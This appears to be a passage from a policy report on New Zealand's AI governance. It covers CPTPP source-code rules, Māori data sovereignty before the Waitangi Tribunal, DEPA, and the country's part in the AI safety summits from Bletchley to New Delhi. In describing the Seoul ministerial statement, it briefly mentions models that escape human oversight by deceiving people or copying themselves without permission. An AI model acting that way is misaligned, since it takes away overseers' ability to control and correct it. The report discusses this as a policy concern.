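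- **Source code during an investigation.** If a regulator can demand the code only after a complaint, the answer is less certain. The demand may not amount to a condition of sale or use.

Whether the rule applies also depends on who owns the software. The United States is not a member of the CPTPP, so an American company could benefit from the rule only if it held the software through a subsidiary in a member country. The same law might therefore be open to challenge over the Australian product but not over an American one.

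New Zealand could defend compulsory disclosure before sale under the CPTPP's general exceptions by arguing that the regulator needed the code to enforce the law against discrimination. It would have to show that disclosure was necessary, and Australia could reply that test results or a written explanation would be enough. That would be a good reply for many systems, because a machine-learning model's behaviour depends largely on numbers learned from data, and its source code may reveal little about why it rejected a particular applicant.

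The CPTPP is therefore the treaty that constrains the hiring law, though Parliament could avoid most of the difficulty by requiring explanations and tests instead of source code. MFAT's *Wai 2522 E-commerce Report* (2022), a briefing to the trade minister, mentions provisions in some of New Zealand's other agreements that let regulators require source code for regulatory reasons. Those provisions do not relax the CPTPP's rules for its members.

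### Māori data and the Waitangi Tribunal

The source-code rule was also part of a case that Māori claimants brought against the Crown in the Waitangi Tribunal, a permanent commission of inquiry that hears claims that the Crown has breached Te Tiriti. On 18 November 2021 the Tribunal (2021) published a report on whether the CPTPP's electronic commerce chapter was consistent with the Crown's obligations.

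The claim concerned Māori data sovereignty. For many Māori this covers more than privacy, because data can carry genealogy and mātauranga Māori, the body of Māori knowledge and ways of seeing the world. The Tribunal treated mātauranga Māori as a taonga, a treasure that the Crown has a duty to actively protect. *Mātauranga Māori, Data and Digital Trade*, by the claimants' successor body, Ngā Toki Whakarururanga, argues that guardianship of such treasures requires Māori systems of data governance, and that trade rules restrict New Zealand's ability to adopt these systems later.

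The Tribunal found significant risks to Māori interests in the combined effect of the rules on cross-border data flows, data localisation and source code. It found no breach in the rule on equal treatment of digital products. The Crown had argued that the treaty's exceptions dealt with the risks. The Tribunal disagreed, and RNZ's *Waitangi Tribunal finds Crown failed to meet Treaty obligations* reports that it considered a "reactive or passive position" insufficient. An exception gives New Zealand a defence after it has acted, but officials who fear a trade dispute may never propose a measure, a problem trade lawyers call regulatory chill. The Tribunal saw a material risk of this but accepted that the risk was hard to measure.

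Unusually, the Tribunal made no recommendations. It noted that the Crown had begun to work more constructively with Māori on trade and that some aspects of the breach were already being put right.

In September 2022 MFAT officials proposed to continue that work, report to ministers again in 18 months and make no public announcement. They had already changed how they negotiated. New Zealand's agreement with Britain provides for an early review of its digital chapter, and its agreement with the European Union recognises the government's ability to protect Māori rights and interests in digital trade. Ngā Toki Whakarururanga acknowledged progress in the EU agreement but alleged that it breached Te Tiriti. Officials also reported that Māori, who are exporters of digital products as well as guardians of data, held a range of views.

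MFAT's answer on regulatory chill is unconvincing. Officials told the minister that it had not happened, citing a long list of domestic projects on Māori data. But regulatory chill stops rules from being proposed, so a list of existing projects can't show that it hasn't happened. In an annex to the same briefing, officials said they were drafting a letter to other agencies to prevent "overly cautious policy development".

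DEPA adds little to the legal risk the Tribunal identified, because its articles on data flows and localisation create no obligations and it has no source-code rule. If New Zealand required companies to store certain Māori data in the country, another government could challenge the requirement under the CPTPP but not under DEPA's article on computing facilities. But DEPA helps to spread the rules the claimants objected to, because new members have to meet a similar standard.

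### New members and later agreements

South Korea applied in September 2021 and became the first new member on 3 May 2024. *Singapore, Chile, New Zealand announce Republic of Korea's successful accession* (Rahmat Lim & Partners, 2024) gives the same date for the announcement. China applied in November 2021, Canada in May 2022, Costa Rica in December 2022 and Peru in May 2023. The members set up a working group on South Korea's application within about a month, but took nine months to do so for China's.

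It is unclear how far the four later applications had progressed by late 2026. China's is probably the hardest, because Chinese law restricts some transfers of data abroad and requires some companies to store data locally. The members decide by consensus, so New Zealand can block an applicant whose terms it doesn't accept. This gives New Zealand unusual leverage for a country of its size, though that leverage has more to do with data than with AI.

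The members have shown less interest in joint work on AI. A joint committee of officials runs the treaty, and every government reports on its progress at each meeting. The Korea Times (2023) reported that when South Korea's negotiations concluded in June 2023, the parties named electronic invoicing, consumer protection, trade documents and data transfers as promising areas for joint projects. The list did not include AI, and no joint committee project on AI has become public since.

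Other governments have also put AI into trade agreements. The UK government's *UK-Australia Free Trade Agreement* has an article on AI and emerging technologies in its innovation chapter. On 14 November 2026, the members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) signed a digital economy agreement in Manila. Its common rules cover AI, and Cepeda (2026) reports in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* that it should start in early 2027, with countries moving at different speeds. The EU-ASEAN Business Council (2025) had urged the negotiators to draw on DEPA, among other agreements. Singapore belongs to both DEPA and ASEAN, so DEPA probably had some influence, but a lobby group's advice doesn't show where the AI rules came from.

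### Whether a soft clause changes anything

Supporters of soft clauses like Article 8.2 see them as a first step, giving governments a shared vocabulary and a reason to talk so that they can agree on something firmer later. MFAT accepted in 2020 that governments had more to learn about AI before they could write trade rules for it. Digital trade has a precedent in the temporary moratorium on customs duties for electronic transmissions, which WTO members adopted in 1998 and kept renewing. New Zealand then secured permanent bans in some of its trade agreements, including a binding one in DEPA.

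Sceptics can quote the same analysis, in which MFAT said that DEPA's commitments matched existing policy. New Zealand had accepted very similar principles through the OECD a year earlier and could have written its AI strategy and guidance the same way without DEPA.

The sceptics have the better case so far. The customs moratorium was temporary but set a clear rule from the start, whereas Article 8.2 lets each government decide what a framework is. Similar clauses in later treaties show that negotiators accept the wording, but a change in how anyone develops or uses AI would be stronger evidence. Firmer rules may come through the CPTPP instead. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada has published thirteen recommendations for updating that agreement's electronic commerce chapter, including on AI governance.

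DEPA lists mutual recognition as one way its members may cooperate, so they could agree to accept one another's tests of AI systems. A New Zealand company that had its hiring software checked for bias in Auckland would then not have to repeat the check in Singapore or Seoul.

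## New Zealand at the AI summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

For DEPA's members to accept one another's tests of AI systems, each country would need people who can carry them out. Governments took up that problem for the most powerful models at a series of summits, the first at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The summit texts are all soft law, and New Zealand has endorsed at least one from every summit, though it joined the Bletchley text almost a year late.

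| Summit | Text | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Absent; joined on 23 October 2024 |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders' declaration | Did not sign |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders' statement of intent on AI safety science | Did not sign |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministerial statement | Signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Signed |
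| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit Declaration | Endorsed |

### Missing Bletchley

The Bletchley summit came less than three weeks after New Zealand's 2023 election, while the outgoing ministers were caretakers. According to RNZ's *New Zealand representatives to join world-first global AI summit* (2023), officials expected to go, but MBIE was still discussing with Britain what level of representation was appropriate under a caretaker government. Nobody represented New Zealand, and RNZ's *A.I safety commitment signed by 29 countries, NZ not present at summit* (2023) gave that as the reason the country did not sign the summit's AI safety commitment. The caretaker period probably explains the absence but doesn't fully excuse it, since an official can attend without committing the country to anything.

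Twenty-eight countries and the European Union did take part, including Chile and Singapore, New Zealand's DEPA partners. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is mainly about "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the best then available. The governments accepted that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed to support an international network of research on frontier safety and to adopt domestic policies that matched the risks, including tools for safety testing and expertise within government. They also accepted that approaches could differ between countries and that rules should be "pro-innovation and proportionate", so a government with a light-touch approach could easily sign.

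A new government took office in New Zealand later that November, but it did not join the declaration for another eleven months. Judith Collins announced the decision in the New Zealand Government's *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*. She argued that "important safety standards and pressure will be applied on the international stage", and presented the declaration, the Seoul ministerial statement and the OECD AI Principles as a single position on responsible use. She focused on productivity and a coming strategy to encourage the use of AI, and did not mention frontier models or catastrophic harm or explain the delay.

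New Zealand researchers had wanted more from the summit. In the Science Media Centre's *AI Safety Summit in the UK* (2023), Andrew Lensen hoped the summit would produce international safety standards that New Zealand could draw on for its own regulation. Collin Bjork of Massey University pointed out that the word "Indigenous" did not appear in the organisers' 45-page discussion paper. It isn't in the final declaration either. A New Zealand delegation would have been well placed to raise the omission, although there is no sign that officials planned to.

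### The split at Seoul

The Seoul summit produced three texts. On 21 May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed a declaration and a statement of intent on safety science. The next day, ministers from 27 countries, including New Zealand, and a representative of the European Union agreed the third text. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, reproduces all three.

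The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) contains the most specific language on AI safety of any summit text New Zealand has accepted. The version published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications describes two kinds of severe risk. A model might give real help to someone making chemical or biological weapons, or it might escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

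Two of the commitments matter most for New Zealand:

- **Frameworks for frontier models.** Ministers "recognize our role to establish frameworks for managing risks" from frontier models available in their own countries. This covers New Zealand, where people use such models but nobody builds them. The neighbouring commitment, on promoting outside evaluation, covers only models developed in a minister's own country, so it hardly affects New Zealand.
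- **Thresholds.** Ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the point at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

They also planned to share testing methods and data through their "AI safety institutes or other relevant institutions". New Zealand did not have an AI safety institute, which is a publicly backed body that tests advanced models and studies their risks.

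In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the leaders said that they might share information about models' capabilities and risks, build evaluations together and monitor safety incidents. They also said they aimed to form an international network. It became the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024.

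New Zealand probably would not have been among the leaders even if it had attended Bletchley. The chair's statement from the second day there, *Safety Testing* (2023), lists the same governments: the G7 countries, Australia, South Korea, Singapore and the European Union. Most of the countries at Bletchley were also outside that group. Singapore's presence shows that a small population did not rule a country out. Kenya was a founding member of the network and had signed only the ministerial statement, so countries did not have to sign the leaders' texts to join.

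There is no public record of a formal link between New Zealand and the network. In practice, New Zealand has no specialist body to take part in joint testing, so its officials depend on what foreign institutes publish or what allies choose to tell them.

New Zealand has had a member on the advisory panel for the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on the risks of advanced AI led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Participating governments nominated members to the panel, and Gill Jolly of MBIE was New Zealand's member for the first full edition, published in January 2025. The panel advises on the report but does not write it, so New Zealand can comment without having to do its own research.

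New Zealanders also contributed outside the summits. Peter Gluckman and Hema Sridhar of Koi Tū, an Auckland think tank, led the writing of a 2024 guide for the International Science Council, a global group of scientific bodies. Koi Tū's *NZ researchers drive work on international AI framework* describes it as a way to evaluate any fast-moving technology by its effects on wellbeing, the economy, the environment and geopolitics, as well as its technical design. They launched it at the New Zealand embassy in Paris, with Collins as a guest. Sridhar called the framework a checklist, which could help a ministry decide what to ask about an AI system. Specialists would still have to test whether a particular model could help someone make a weapon.

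### From severe risk to access and growth

The agenda had changed by the Paris summit of February 2025. The statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists New Zealand among 58 states that signed, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission. Its first priority is wider access to AI, to reduce the gap between countries that have the technology and those that don't. The signatories also wanted to avoid concentrated markets and make AI sustainable, and they welcomed a plan to track its energy use. On safety, they praised the work at Bletchley and Seoul and noted the voluntary commitments launched there, but the statement contains no proposals on thresholds.

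The United States and Britain did not sign. Britain objected that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. By signing, New Zealand differed from two of its closest security partners, though Australia and Canada also signed. It is unclear who represented New Zealand, and no minister seems to have explained the decision publicly. The statement required no new law or spending, which probably made it easy to accept.

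The New Delhi summit continued the change of subject. Shane Reti had said he would attend. The official list accompanying the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) includes New Zealand among the endorsers. This time the United States and Britain also endorsed the declaration, as did China, Russia and Iran. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that the number of endorsers soon rose from 88 to 91.

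Such different governments could agree partly because the declaration requires so little of them. They "take note of" a voluntary charter on affordable access to AI resources, and they recognise the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of testing tools and benchmarks. In the security section they favour "industry-led voluntary measures", and the word "safety" does not appear anywhere in the declaration.

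Indian officials presented the new emphasis as a gain. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes it as broadening the focus from frontier risks to development and practical uses. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a critic, Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Brakel said delegates had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors with more urgency than ever, but none of this had reached the official outcome.

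AI companies made separate voluntary commitments in New Delhi, including one to test their models better in underrepresented languages. That might benefit speakers of te reo Māori, although the companies were thinking mainly of developing countries.

The change suited the New Zealand government, whose policy was mostly about getting businesses to use AI. But the earlier summits produced the lasting arrangements for frontier AI safety, and New Zealand is largely outside them. By September 2026 Lensen was much less hopeful than he had been. In Tribe (2026), *Should we put the brakes on AI?*, he compared the summits to the UN climate conferences and said they did not seem to have brought systemic change.

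### Who should speak for New Zealand

Lensen was responding to a sudden rise in concern about AI. The heads of AI companies had called for international cooperation to slow development, after hacking incidents involving AI agents and a public warning from a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic. New Zealand academics disagreed about which dangers mattered most, but several thought the country needed a national body for AI.

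Alistair Knott, who co-led the GPAI project on social media, argued for a government AI office. Mitchell reported his view that the lack of one was becoming harder to justify as other countries moved their AI policy work into formal institutions. Supporters wanted a government-led body that would coordinate agencies, universities, industry and civil society, and represent New Zealand in talks on AI safety. Ministers at Seoul planned to cooperate through institutions that New Zealand lacks, which supports their case. To join in technical testing, however, the office would need engineers, money and access to models as well as policy advisers.

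Lensen proposed an institute like Australia's, with a mandate to oversee how New Zealand uses AI. He doubted that governments would agree to slow AI down. He argued that they had protected the ozone layer because an alternative to the harmful chemicals existed and the cost was much lower. He thought New Zealand's best course was to recover its "moral and ethical leadership" and join other middle powers, as the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, had urged at Davos in January.

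It is hard for New Zealand to find a coalition to join. Nolan found that people who had hoped for one in New Delhi were disappointed by the lack of concrete progress. Several obvious partners, including Australia, Japan, Norway and South Korea, already belong to Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains. They could still work together on safety, but might hesitate if it meant a dispute with the United States.

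Cassandra Mudgway, a law lecturer at the University of Canterbury, warned against centring the discussion on frontier models, because people already use AI to make sexualised deepfakes, mostly of women and girls. She did not dismiss a global agreement, and noted that governments had limited nuclear technology in similarly tense times. Alexander Gillespie, a law professor at the University of Waikato, had a different emphasis. In *Prioritise the greatest risks* (2026), he offered three principles for a stronger national strategy on global AI risk.

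The two priorities compete less than they seem to, because Parliament can outlaw deepfakes on its own, while New Zealand can do little alone about a model that a company trains in California. Mudgway's warning is therefore more useful for deciding what New Zealand should legislate than what it should raise abroad.

Tom Barraclough, founder of the Brainbox Institute, suggested a narrower role. He thought New Zealand could have an outsized influence on technical standards, which help different organisations' systems work together (Manhire, 2026, *What could NZ do better as the clouds of AI apocalypse circle*). He also wanted some national coordination, and worried that he could not name an MP able to keep up with the subject.

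The opposition parties took up parts of this in the election campaign. Labour promised an Office of AI in a plan that also covered copyright and support for schools and businesses (Mitchell, *Labour unveils AI plan with tougher rules in New Zealand*, 2026). The Greens pledged to regulate AI, the Otago Daily Times reported in October (*'We don't work for AI'*, 2026).

The government's position is clearest in officials' June 2026 advice to ministers about a Pax Silica summit in Washington. MFAT and MBIE described New Zealand's policy as "a non-regulatory approach to AI development". The United States would let New Zealand observe only if it endorsed a statement in favour of "pro-innovation regulation", which officials thought was broadly consistent with existing policy.

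They also had a practical reason to go, because embassy staff could use the meeting to discuss access to American models, including early access. New Zealand was likely to keep relying on these models, and the United States had recently taken steps to limit access to frontier models such as Anthropic's Mythos. The released briefing does not record the ministers' decision. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports nearly three dozen signatories.

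This is a reasonable aim for a country that buys its AI from abroad, and more concrete than moral leadership. But New Zealand would be asking for access with little to offer in return. A testing institute could make it a more useful partner, because developers and other governments benefit from finding faults in a model early. The released parts of the briefing do not consider that option.

### A caretaker government again

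The election of 7 November 2026 left these questions open, as the final count gave neither side a majority. Xinhua's *New Zealand PM says coalition negotiations could take time after election deadlock* (2026) reports that caretaker prime minister Christopher Luxon opened formal talks with the small Opportunity Party, whose support his three-party coalition now needs. According to Neville's *Wtf is going on and other burning post-election questions, answered* (2026), Labour, the Greens and Te Pāti Māori would fall short of a majority even with Opportunity's support. Labour is therefore unlikely to set up its Office of AI soon, unless the talks fail and voters go back to the polls.

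While the talks were still going on, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said on 30 November that he would put human control of AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that he proposed a Manchester Compact covering people's ability to intervene in and control AI systems, incident reporting and independent safety checks. The proposal is much closer to the concerns of the Bletchley and Seoul summits than to those of New Delhi.

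No public response from New Zealand could be found as of early December. New Zealand is not in the G20, so it would have to be invited to the negotiations or allowed to join afterwards, as it was with the Bletchley Declaration. Caretaker ministers keep their full legal authority but, where possible, put off decisions with long-term effects. If a decision can't wait, they can check whether a majority in Parliament supports it. They could also send officials to early discussions without committing their successors to the compact.
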